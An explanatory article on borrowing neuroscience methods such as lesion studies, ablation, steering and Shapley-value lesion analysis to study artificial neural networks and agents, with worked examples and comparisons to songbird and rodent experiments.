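# Neuroscience methods in the study of artificial networks and agents: lesions, repeated measurement and tracking through training

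## What can be measured and changed in a brain and in an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many small calculations. The settings for those calculations come from training on examples rather than from a programmer, and the people who build a network usually cannot say how it does what it does. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains and have spent longer developing experiments to address it. Researchers who study networks have borrowed three of their designs: removing a part to see what fails, testing the same system under several conditions, and measuring one system repeatedly while it learns. How well these designs carry over depends on what an experimenter can measure and change in each kind of system.

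### Units, weights and training

A unit is one number that a network computes for a given input, the artificial counterpart of a neuron's activity. The network multiplies each incoming number by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero. Most networks arrange their units in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) stress in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that no single unit has any perceptual or cognitive ability, and that the network's abilities belong to many units together. The comparison with neurons is loose. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a real neuron has a rich chemistry and distinct working parts, and that a brain contains many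 other types of cell that a standard network leaves out.

Training starts with random weights, and the network produces outputs for some examples. A learning rule, nearly always backpropagation, then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. ResNet-50, a popular image network, has over 23 million weights. A run's seed determines its random starting weights. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce sibling networks, which usually perform about equally well but have different weights throughout. A checkpoint is a copy of the network that researchers save during training so they can examine the partly trained network later.

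### Inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is why researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations a network performs, mainly study transformers.

The model splits a text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives each piece a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). This vector is the start of a running sum for that piece. Each later part of the model computes something from the sum and adds the result to it, so the sum at any depth, ignoring a rescaling step, is the first vector plus the outputs of all the parts so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this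 sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a probability for each possible next piece.

Attention heads carry information from one word's sum to another's. For every word, a head multiplies the running sum by learned weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one word times the key of another gives a score, and the score settles how much of the second word's value goes to the first word. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation is

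$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total.

As an example with invented numbers and $d = 4$, suppose the text is "Mary lost her". The query of "her" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Mary", (1, −1, 1, −1) for "lost" and (1, 1, 1, −1) for "her". The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head therefore adds a weighted sum of the values to the position of "her", with about two-thirds of the weight on "Mary". If the value of "Mary" encodes that Mary is one woman, the model can now use this fact at "her", where it has to predict the next word.

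Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because the dot product of two random vectors whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d$. Without this scaling, long vectors would produce scores so large that training would hardly change the weights. A language model also masks later words by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so "lost" can draw on "Mary" and on itself, but not on "her". Without the mask, the model would have access during training to the word it is being trained to predict.

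The original transformer had eight attention heads in each layer. Elhage and colleagues show mathematically that each head adds a separate term to the running sum. This makes lesion studies convenient, because deleting a head amounts to leaving one term out of the sum.

Feed-forward blocks work on one word at a time. In the original model, a block expands the 512 numbers into 2,048 units, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. A language model's "neurons" usually means these units, which are hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also gives, is superposition, in which the model spreads each concept over many units because it has to represent far more concepts than it has units. Neuroscientists have long studied a similar property of brain cells, called mixed selectivity. He and colleagues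 remark that brain theorists see a benefit in such mixing because it makes the code flexible, while interpretability researchers mostly see an obstacle.

A network is an agent when it chooses actions in an environment over many steps. A network that labels photographs handles each one separately, but when a network plays a video game, each move changes the next screen it receives. This complicates experiments because a damaged agent that takes a wrong turn early on spends the rest of the run in situations the intact agent would never have met. Its later mistakes may come more from those situations than from the missing part.

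### Three designs from brain research

A lesion is damage to part of the brain, and a lesion study infers what that part does from what the person or animal can no longer do. In the textbook version of the classic language cases, the patients Paul Broca described in the 1860s had damage toward the front of the left hemisphere and could hardly speak, although they understood much of what they heard. Carl Wernicke's patients had damage further back, and they spoke fluently but understood poorly.

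*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes how lesions can be used to separate functions. A lesion that impairs function A but not function B shows a single dissociation. This may happen because A is the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. If a lesion in a different area impairs B but not A, the two results form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain. Neuroscientists usually conclude that the two functions depend on separate parts of the brain, though some dispute this inference.

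In a within-subject design, researchers measure the same subject under every condition. He et al. use the search for face-processing areas as an example of a contrast between conditions. Volunteers in a scanner look at pictures of faces and objects, and the researchers pick out the regions that respond more to the faces. Nancy Kanwisher's group identified the fusiform face area this way in 1997. Each volunteer sees both kinds of picture because brains differ in size and in how strongly they respond in general. If one group saw faces and another saw objects, those differences would mix with the effect of the pictures. The first condition can affect the second through tiredness or practice, so experimenters vary the order.

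A longitudinal study follows the same subjects over time. For example, to learn whether a brain region starts to respond to written words before or after a child can read, a team can scan the same children every year from age four. Comparing four-year-olds with eight-year-olds in a single year would be quicker, but the groups differ in more than age, and the comparison could not show which change came first in any one child.

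Networks also develop during training, starting from random weights, and Doerig and colleagues suggest comparing the stages with those of a child's development. In one of their examples, the performance of networks trained to classify and caption images predicts the order in which children learn words, even after accounting for word frequency. They concede that nobody knows which aspects of a network's training correspond to learning within a lifetime and which to evolution, so a match in order is suggestive at best.

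### What an experimenter can reach

Doerig and colleagues make a neuroscientific case for running brain experiments on networks. Their programme, neuroconnectionism, expresses theories about the brain as networks and tests them against behaviour and brain recordings. They call networks "transparent boxes", in reply to critics who call them black boxes, because researchers can access every unit and connection and run experiments orders of magnitude faster than on any brain. Lesioning a network can also test a theory about the brain. If a network predicts recordings from the visual system well, but less well once researchers remove its feedback connections, that is some evidence that feedback matters in the visual system too.

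The programme takes its standard of success from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When a network fails, the failure counts against that network but not against the core idea, as long as the programme as a whole keeps producing new predictions that turn out to be correct. This seems a good reason to do the experiments, but it is a poor reason to believe that any particular network works like a brain. The programme's own record is also a reason for caution, since Doerig and colleagues report that better engineering performance had stopped bringing better predictions of neural firing.

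In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of artificial networks and says he knows little neuroscience, lists six advantages he has over a neuroscientist. Some are more solid than others.

A researcher can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to exactly the same units. They also have every connection and its strength, or weight. A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, leaves out the strengths. The complete connectome of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour. The missing weights might account for this, but researchers have every weight of many artificial networks and still understand few of them.

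The third advantage is that many units share weights. An image network repeats the same detector at every location, so by Olah's count the early visual part of one such network, InceptionV1, has only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. A person can look at 1,000 units one by one. The advantage is smaller in language models. They reuse weights across word positions, but a model with 96 layers, a running sum of 10,000 numbers and the usual four units per number in each layer would still have about 3.8 million feed-forward units.

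Fourth, a researcher can start from random noise and adjust an image until it drives a chosen unit as hard as possible. Everything that appears in the image is there because it raised the unit's activity, which helps distinguish a dog-head detector from an ear detector. Neuroscientists have tried the same with a network that models the real neuron. Doerig and colleagues welcome this as a causal test that goes beyond correlation. Olah is doubtful, since the image might contain things that drive the model but don't affect the neuron.

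Neuroscientists can switch off some neurons with light after genetically modifying them (optogenetics), but researchers can set a unit in an artificial network to any value with a line of code. Olah cites a 2020 study in which Hilton and colleagues removed part of a game-playing agent (ablation), which blinded it to one particular enemy but left its other skills intact, a result called a single dissociation. The last item on Olah's list is that everyone can study the same individual. Researchers in different institutions all know that unit 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it.

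The difference in experimental control is greatest between artificial networks and human lesion studies. Bell and Bultitude note that researchers cannot control where a patient's brain is damaged, what the patient's health and life were like before, or how long after the injury the tests take place. A stroke follows the blood vessels rather than functional borders, and the brain may have reorganised by the time of testing. Switching a region off briefly avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields were worse at inhibiting eye movements, while temporary inactivation of the same area made healthy people better at it. In a network, the experimenter can choose which part to disable, test the same network before and after, and restore the part exactly. The experimenter can also give identical copies different treatments, or rerun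 the training from the same seed with one thing changed.

All of this requires access to the model's weights. A model behind an API, an interface that only passes text or other data in and out, is hard to probe directly, much like a brain, as He and colleagues note.

### What a network lacks

Volunteers in a brain study come from a population that exists independently of the study, and statistics lets researchers generalise to it. Networks have no such population, because people choose the design, the data and the number of seeds, and often train only one large model. This makes Olah's sixth advantage, that researchers can all study the same network, less attractive, since a hundred studies of InceptionV1 still cover only one network. Likewise, running a million sentences through one language model measures that model very precisely but gives hardly any information about others trained in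 a similar way.

Artificial networks also lack a shared anatomy. Human brains vary, but the fusiform face area lies in roughly the same place in most people, so different laboratories can refer to the same region. A unit's number within a layer identifies it only within its own network. Shuffling the units of a feed-forward block along with their connections would not change the model's behaviour, and a network trained from another seed may have a similar detector anywhere or none at all. The problem is worse for the running sum, whose individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole vector space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. To compare a part across two networks, researchers need a criterion for calling it the same part, usually what it responds to.

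He and colleagues add that natural behaviour, the starting point for much animal research, is hard to define for a network, which has few innate behaviours. They suggest looking at what deployed models mostly do.

### Present, used, and used in a particular way

Full access to a network makes it easy to find information in it, which can mislead researchers. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A researcher records the activity in one layer and trains a probe, a small separate program, to tell from that activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer.

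Information that a probe can read at some location in a network may still do nothing there. He and colleagues caution that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the subject's grammatical number, that a powerful probe may do part of the computation itself, and that the model may not need the information the probe reads. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty in mice, where they can read many types of information from activity all over the brain, often without showing that the information matters for behaviour at that location.

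A researcher has to change the information to show that the model uses it. If the model starts mixing up "is" and "are" after the researcher erases the subject's number, the model depended on that information. A subtler test replaces the activity from a sentence with a plural subject with activity recorded from "The key to the cabinet". If the model now writes "is", changing that activity was enough to change the verb. He and colleagues point out that this swap does not prove the activity is necessary, since the model might produce the same verb in another way.

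Both results together still do not show how the model uses the number. It might match the verb to the grammatical subject or to the first noun in the sentence, and in this example both rules give the same verb. They give different verbs for "Near the cabinets the key", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. A researcher who claims that the model tracks subjects needs to test sentences like this one, and should find that altering the number at "key" changes the verb's number while altering it at "cabinets" does not.

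Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that systems structured very differently from the brain can predict human behaviour, or the activity of certain brain areas, quite well. A transformer and a reader might both give most weight to "Mary" in "Mary lost her", but an attention head computes this weight by multiplying queries and keys, while attention in a brain works largely by changing how strongly neurons respond.

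## How parts of a network are removed and what the removal shows

A researcher ablates part of a network by overwriting some of the numbers inside it while the program runs and looking at how the output changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a typical case. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When they removed a group of 18 units, the model answered Simba, and the probability of Scar fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random units from the same layers left it at 0.91. Goodfire did not report why it chose 18 units or what it wrote in their place. Both choices can change the result, and so can the choice of measure and comparison ablation.

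### The part and what replaces it

The part can be anything from a single weight to a whole layer. Deleting a weight cuts one connection, while silencing a unit cuts all of that unit's connections at once. In a transformer the usual targets are units, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A researcher can also remove a direction, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many units. This suits a transformer's running sum, where single coordinates mean little. If $h$ is the activity and $v$ is a pattern of length 1, the ablated activity is

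$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the activity is $h = (3, 1)$ and the pattern is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the amount of the pattern in the activity is $h \cdot v = 2.6$, and subtracting $2.6v$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$.

A network's structural modules may not match its functional ones. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained networks made of two modules, each of which received its own handwritten digit. They used three measures, including ablation, to test how far each module specialised in its digit. Modules whose wiring counted as clearly separate specialised only weakly, and strong specialisation appeared only when almost no connections ran between them.

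The next choice is what to put in place of the removed part's output. Zero is the simplest option, but most units and heads have an average level of activity that the rest of the network has come to depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on an input $x$ into its average $\mu$ and the deviation $\delta(x)$ from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation replaces the output with its average and so removes only the deviation, which depends on the input.

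Resample ablation replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input, and repeats this with many inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this method, which averages the effects of many real activities, from mean ablation, which inserts a single average activity. If a unit is −1 or 1 equally often, mean ablation sets it to 0, a value it never takes. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement activity from one particular altered input, such as "The key to the cabinet" for "The keys to the cabinet". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the activity with the constant that harms the model least.

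These schemes can give completely different results for the same units. Yavuz asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and picked 12 units that had a large effect when set to zero. Yavuz measured the margin, the raw score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 units cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the chosen units' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The units had nearly the same activity on every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from a level of about 2.5. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information about particular capitals.

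The evidence is mixed on whether mean ablation or resampling is better than setting units to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting a unit to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero in their image networks, so they used zero throughout. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) reports that in a vision transformer, replacing neurons with zero or the mean made almost no difference, and nearly all the loss depended on which neurons the researchers removed. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. A claim that holds under two or three kinds of replacement is much better supported than one that holds only under zero.

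### The measure and the control

Accuracy is easy to understand but coarse, because it changes only when the model's first choice changes. The margin also shows smaller effects. If an ablation removes 60% of the margin, the model still answers Scar but is closer to switching, and if it removes more than 100%, the model prefers Simba. To measure general damage, researchers usually use the loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text.

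Any ablation takes away some of the network's capacity, so a drop in performance alone is weak evidence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this with a random control. They look for circuits, small sets of parts that together produce a behaviour, and compare each circuit $S$ with a random set $C$ drawn from the rest of the model:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(C\ \text{removed}) - \text{acc}(S\ \text{removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

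Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when intact, 80% with the random set removed and 35% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is then (0.80 − 0.35)/0.90 = 0.5. The random set must match the circuit in the number and types of its parts. In one model, feed-forward blocks were about 4% of the parts but as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set that ignored type would consist almost entirely of attention heads, and removing it would be a much milder lesion.

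A random control shows that a part matters more than an arbitrary part of the same kind, but not that it matters for one task in particular. Li and Subramani tested that separately. In five language models, they found a circuit for each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, by estimating how much each part affected the answer. Then they removed the circuit for one task and tested the model on another. When the parts were whole heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second way of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, so the parts that passed the random control were important for nearly every task, not just one.

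Circuits made of single units were far more specific, in that removing a task's own units did much more harm than removing another task's. But these circuits varied a great deal from one example to the next, and units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

Ablating units that lack the role being studied is also a useful control in agents. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes an agent that learned a complex task by combining simpler ones it already knew. Ablating the units that encoded the value of its possible actions slowed this learning, but ablating units without that role did not.

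### Graded lesions and steering

A graded lesion removes a network in steps and gives a curve instead of a single number. Morcos and colleagues used such curves to compare image classifiers that had learned something general with classifiers that had memorised their training examples. They produced memorisers by shuffling some of the training labels, so that no general rule could predict them. Then they set growing numbers of units to zero in random order, and repeated this with different orders so that the result would not depend on which units went first. Accuracy on the training data fell to chance in every network, but it fell sooner in the memorisers. This is probably because memorising takes up more of the network, so a random lesion is more likely to remove something the network uses.

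Shuffled labels are an artificial case, so the paper also compared networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures. Of 200 such networks, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

Steering is the opposite operation. The researcher adds a pattern to the network's activity, as a neuroscientist might stimulate a brain region instead of damaging it:

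$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A researcher can also vary the strength $\alpha$. With the numbers used above and $\alpha = 2$, the activity (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6). To find a pattern for politeness, for example, a researcher can record the activity for many polite and many rude sentences and subtract the rude average from the polite one. If adding the difference to the activity makes the model's replies more polite, the pattern can cause politeness, though the model may not normally rely on it.

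Yavuz's second study shows that copying activity into units has a different effect from zeroing them. The study used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 chosen units from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the two-step question. Three small language models then began their answers with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases. Copying into 12 random units never had this effect. The copied activity raised the score of the intermediate name about as much as it lowered the score of the right answer, while zeroing a group of 12 units mainly lowered the score of the right answer.

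Yavuz also copied in activity from unrelated two-step questions, and this removed most of the margin too. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than from inserting Simba, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that the 12 units held the intermediate name.

### States the network never met in training

Ablation and steering both give later layers activity that may never have occurred in training, and nobody knows in advance how those layers will respond. *The Hydra Effect* calls such activity "out-of-distribution" and expects zero ablation to produce it unless layers were randomly skipped during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a head irrelevant to the task can disturb later parts that are relevant, because all parts read from the same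 running sum. Researchers who cut a model down to a small circuit by zeroing everything else therefore have to keep more of the model than if they had set the removed parts to their mean activity.

An intervention that uses only natural values for each unit can still produce an unnatural combination of values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a circle. Suppose the natural activity of two units always lies within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of about $1.41r$ from the origin.

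Their example of harm is small enough to check by hand. A network feeds four numbers into three units, each of which replaces a negative total with zero, and adds up the three results. A positive sum means class A. The natural activities for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which produce sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both produce 0. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the two B activities produces sums of 0.5 and 0.25, so both now count as A, and the steering seems to have worked.

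In the first case, however, the entire sum comes from the third unit, which is silent for all four natural activities. The steering therefore opened a route that the network does not otherwise use. Moving the steered activity to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activities returns the sum to zero, and the network no longer answers A.

A departure from natural activity has no effect on the rest of the network if the next layer's weights cancel the added pattern exactly. But Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which a steered activity gives the expected answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another. They found that three common techniques, including adding a difference of averages, moved real networks' activity away from its natural range. They recommend reporting how far the activity moved and repeating the test in several contexts. They also trained one technique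 to stay closer to natural activity, which reduced the problem but did not guarantee that no hidden route remained.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

An ablation that passes these checks shows that the part is necessary in the limited sense that this network, with everything else in place, does worse without it. If performance doesn't change, the part may still have been working, because other parts can compensate for its loss. To test whether the part is sufficient, researchers keep it and ablate the rest.

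A group of 12 units has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all to examine which units were necessary. In the *Lion King* question, copying activity into 4 of the 12 units was enough to change one model's preferred answer to Simba, while the other two models needed 7 and 8. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it alone, so neither subset was necessary. Showing once that a group of units can change the answer to Simba therefore doesn't show that they are the only units that can. However, the models were small, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 units.

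Neither kind of result shows what a part computes. The 12 units in the capital questions were necessary because they supplied a constant, and many of Li and Subramani's feed-forward blocks were necessary because almost every task used them. To find out what a part does, researchers also have to look at what it responds to, though its responses have turned out to be a poor guide to its importance.

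Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of picture, using an index that neuroscientists apply to brain cells:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. In networks that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by ablating it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, contrary to what one would expect.

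Ablating one unit at a time can understate the value of selective units if several of them overlap, and other researchers who removed many units together found selectivity mildly helpful. Ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them, so Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). Their companion paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), reports that networks did not need selectivity and that it sometimes made them worse.

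Recent work on language models suggests that other properties predict importance better. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compares units that respond alike in sibling networks with units that do not, and ablating the shared ones raised the loss much more. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that silencing 28 units, about 0.006% of the model, cut performance by 17.8% when those units were the ones whose impact differed most between a benchmark's questions and random text. Silencing the units with the highest average impact, or units chosen at random, had almost no effect.

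This last result need not contradict Morcos and colleagues, even though the units that mattered were selective. Their index measures only how a unit responds, whereas the 2026 ranking used differences in the unit's impact. Both results fit the idea that a unit's strong response to something is not much evidence that the unit helps handle it.

In 2019 Paul Michel and colleagues removed the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that some heads had recognisable functions, such as tracking grammatical relations, and that many of the others could be removed. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) adds that one head per layer was often enough.

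A head can be redundant for one purpose and not for another. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) zeroed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, and the model became slightly better at predicting text from a standard benchmark. Chowdhury had used the same benchmark to decide which heads were redundant, which makes the gain less impressive. The model also reproduced 91.5% fewer of the passages it had memorised from its training data. The removed heads had been contributing to recitation, which the benchmark did not measure.

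*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* criticises the early pruning studies for scoring each head in isolation. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone does not hurt performance, so both look useless. Removing them together would reveal the mistake, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each added head.

### Every node and link of a game-playing network

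Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network small enough to lesion one piece at a time and then in thousands of combinations. The network was an agent that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had developed both its wiring and its weights from random starting points, and the researchers took the highest scorer from 32 runs. It had 19 nodes and 51 links. Twelve input nodes received a compressed version of two successive screens, and six output nodes represented the possible actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. It scored 175 when it received noise instead of the screen and 129 with its weights shuffled, so it had learned something about the game, though not much.

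First they lesioned each node and each link, one at a time, and had each damaged network play 8,192 games. Cutting off input −1 or input −9 did serious harm, while removing most other nodes had little effect and removing two of them improved the score. The most damaging link to lose was a loop from node 0 back to itself. Yet removing node 0 with all 11 of its links, including the loop, made little difference.

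To combine many lesions into one figure for each part, they used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise fairly. Imagine removing every part of the network and putting the parts back one by one in some order. Each time, note how much the score changes when part $i$ returns. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average change over all possible orders:

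$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders in which they can return, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that return before $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are working. The values of all parts add up to the intact score minus the score with everything removed. A part that never changes the score gets a value of zero, and interchangeable parts get equal values.

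If either of two units, A and B, is enough for a full score of 1, removing just one of them leaves the score unchanged. A researcher who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither does anything. If the researcher removes both, the score falls to 0. When the researcher then restores them one at a time, the first to return raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each unit therefore contributes 1/2 on average over the two possible orders, and these two values add up to the full score.

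The table compares this case with two others.

| Relation between A and B | Score with neither | A only | B only | Both | Cost of removing A, B singly | Shapley values of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| B does harm unless A is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, −1/2 |

The Shapley values of two units are the same whether either unit is enough or both are needed. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculated an interaction for each pair of links. They treated the pair as a single part, took its value, and subtracted what each member contributes when the other is missing. If either of two units is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

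With 51 links there are over two quadrillion possible combinations, so the analysis used a sample of 1,000 orders of removal for the nodes and 1,000 for the links, giving about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Node 0 was now the most important node, although single lesions had not shown it to be important. Most of its importance came from its loop. The link from input −4 to node 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

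Node 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the agent chooses "do nothing" and stops playing. If the researcher also cuts the link from input −4, node 0 stays inactive and the agent plays normally again, roughly as in the table's last row, with the loop as A and the link as B. Removing node 0 entirely did no harm because it removed both the loop and the link. Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, after James Sprague's 1966 experiments on cats, in which a second brain lesion restored vision that a first had impaired.

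Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between the nodes' activities. The lesions that disturbed them most also lowered the score most. The Shapley values showed no such relation, so a researcher who took the match as confirming the single-lesion results could have been misled.

They conclude that single lesions give biased results and are better for testing a specific hypothesis than for mapping functions. The loop and input −4 are convincing evidence that single lesions are poorly suited to mapping functions. But "biased" seems too strong, since the single lesion of node 0 correctly shows what happens when node 0 is deleted. The Shapley value instead measures the node's average contribution across many damaged versions of the network, and most of those versions are further from anything the network met while evolving than a single lesion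 would be. The result also comes from one network of 19 nodes, so it cannot show how common such reversals are in larger ones.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the model uses two of them for each piece of text. The researchers estimated each expert's contribution to arithmetic, then tested the model on school mathematics problems with some experts removed. The intact model got about 65% of the problems right. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values, over a quarter of the total, lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing just one of the experts with the highest values lowered it about as much, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero. The values identify which experts to study, but they do not show how those experts do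 arithmetic. Estimating the values for all 256 experts from 1,000 sampled orders took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

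## How the rest of a network responds to a lesion

Removing a part changes the input to every part that depends on it, so the result of a lesion reflects the remaining parts as well as the missing one. For this reason, silencing a region in songbirds made it look more important than it was, while silencing one half of a region in mice could wrongly make that half look unimportant.

### Recovery in birds and mice

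A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it almost identically. Researchers believe that a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The birds still sang, typically within 20 minutes, but the song had degenerated into something like the babbling of a young bird just starting to learn. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC probably doesn't explain the change.

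The researchers also permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. When these birds first sang again, two days after surgery, their song was much as it had been before. They had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned it.

A researcher might conclude from the injections alone that Nif helps to produce the song, and from the lesions alone that it has no role in singing. To see what happened in the first two days after a lesion, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's resting activity dropped at once and returned over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song was back to normal by the second day and HVC's firing pattern during song by the third. Lesions that destroyed more of Nif changed HVC's activity more.

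Nif therefore seems to provide a background drive that HVC needs in the short term but can adjust to losing. In a computer model of HVC, letting each neuron adjust its own excitability was enough to restore the song, although Otchy and colleagues cannot exclude other mechanisms. They call Nif's role in the song "permissive", whereas an "instructive" area would contribute information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. They found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, but one of these rats later had the area permanently destroyed and performed as before when tested ten days afterwards.

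Yavuz's 12 units in the capital-city questions had something like a permissive role, since they seemed to supply only a constant. But nothing in the model adjusts to the loss, so it would make the same mistakes no matter how long the researcher waited.

A behaviour can recover without its old mechanism fully returning. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was severely disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although the circuit's activity had only partly returned to its earlier form.

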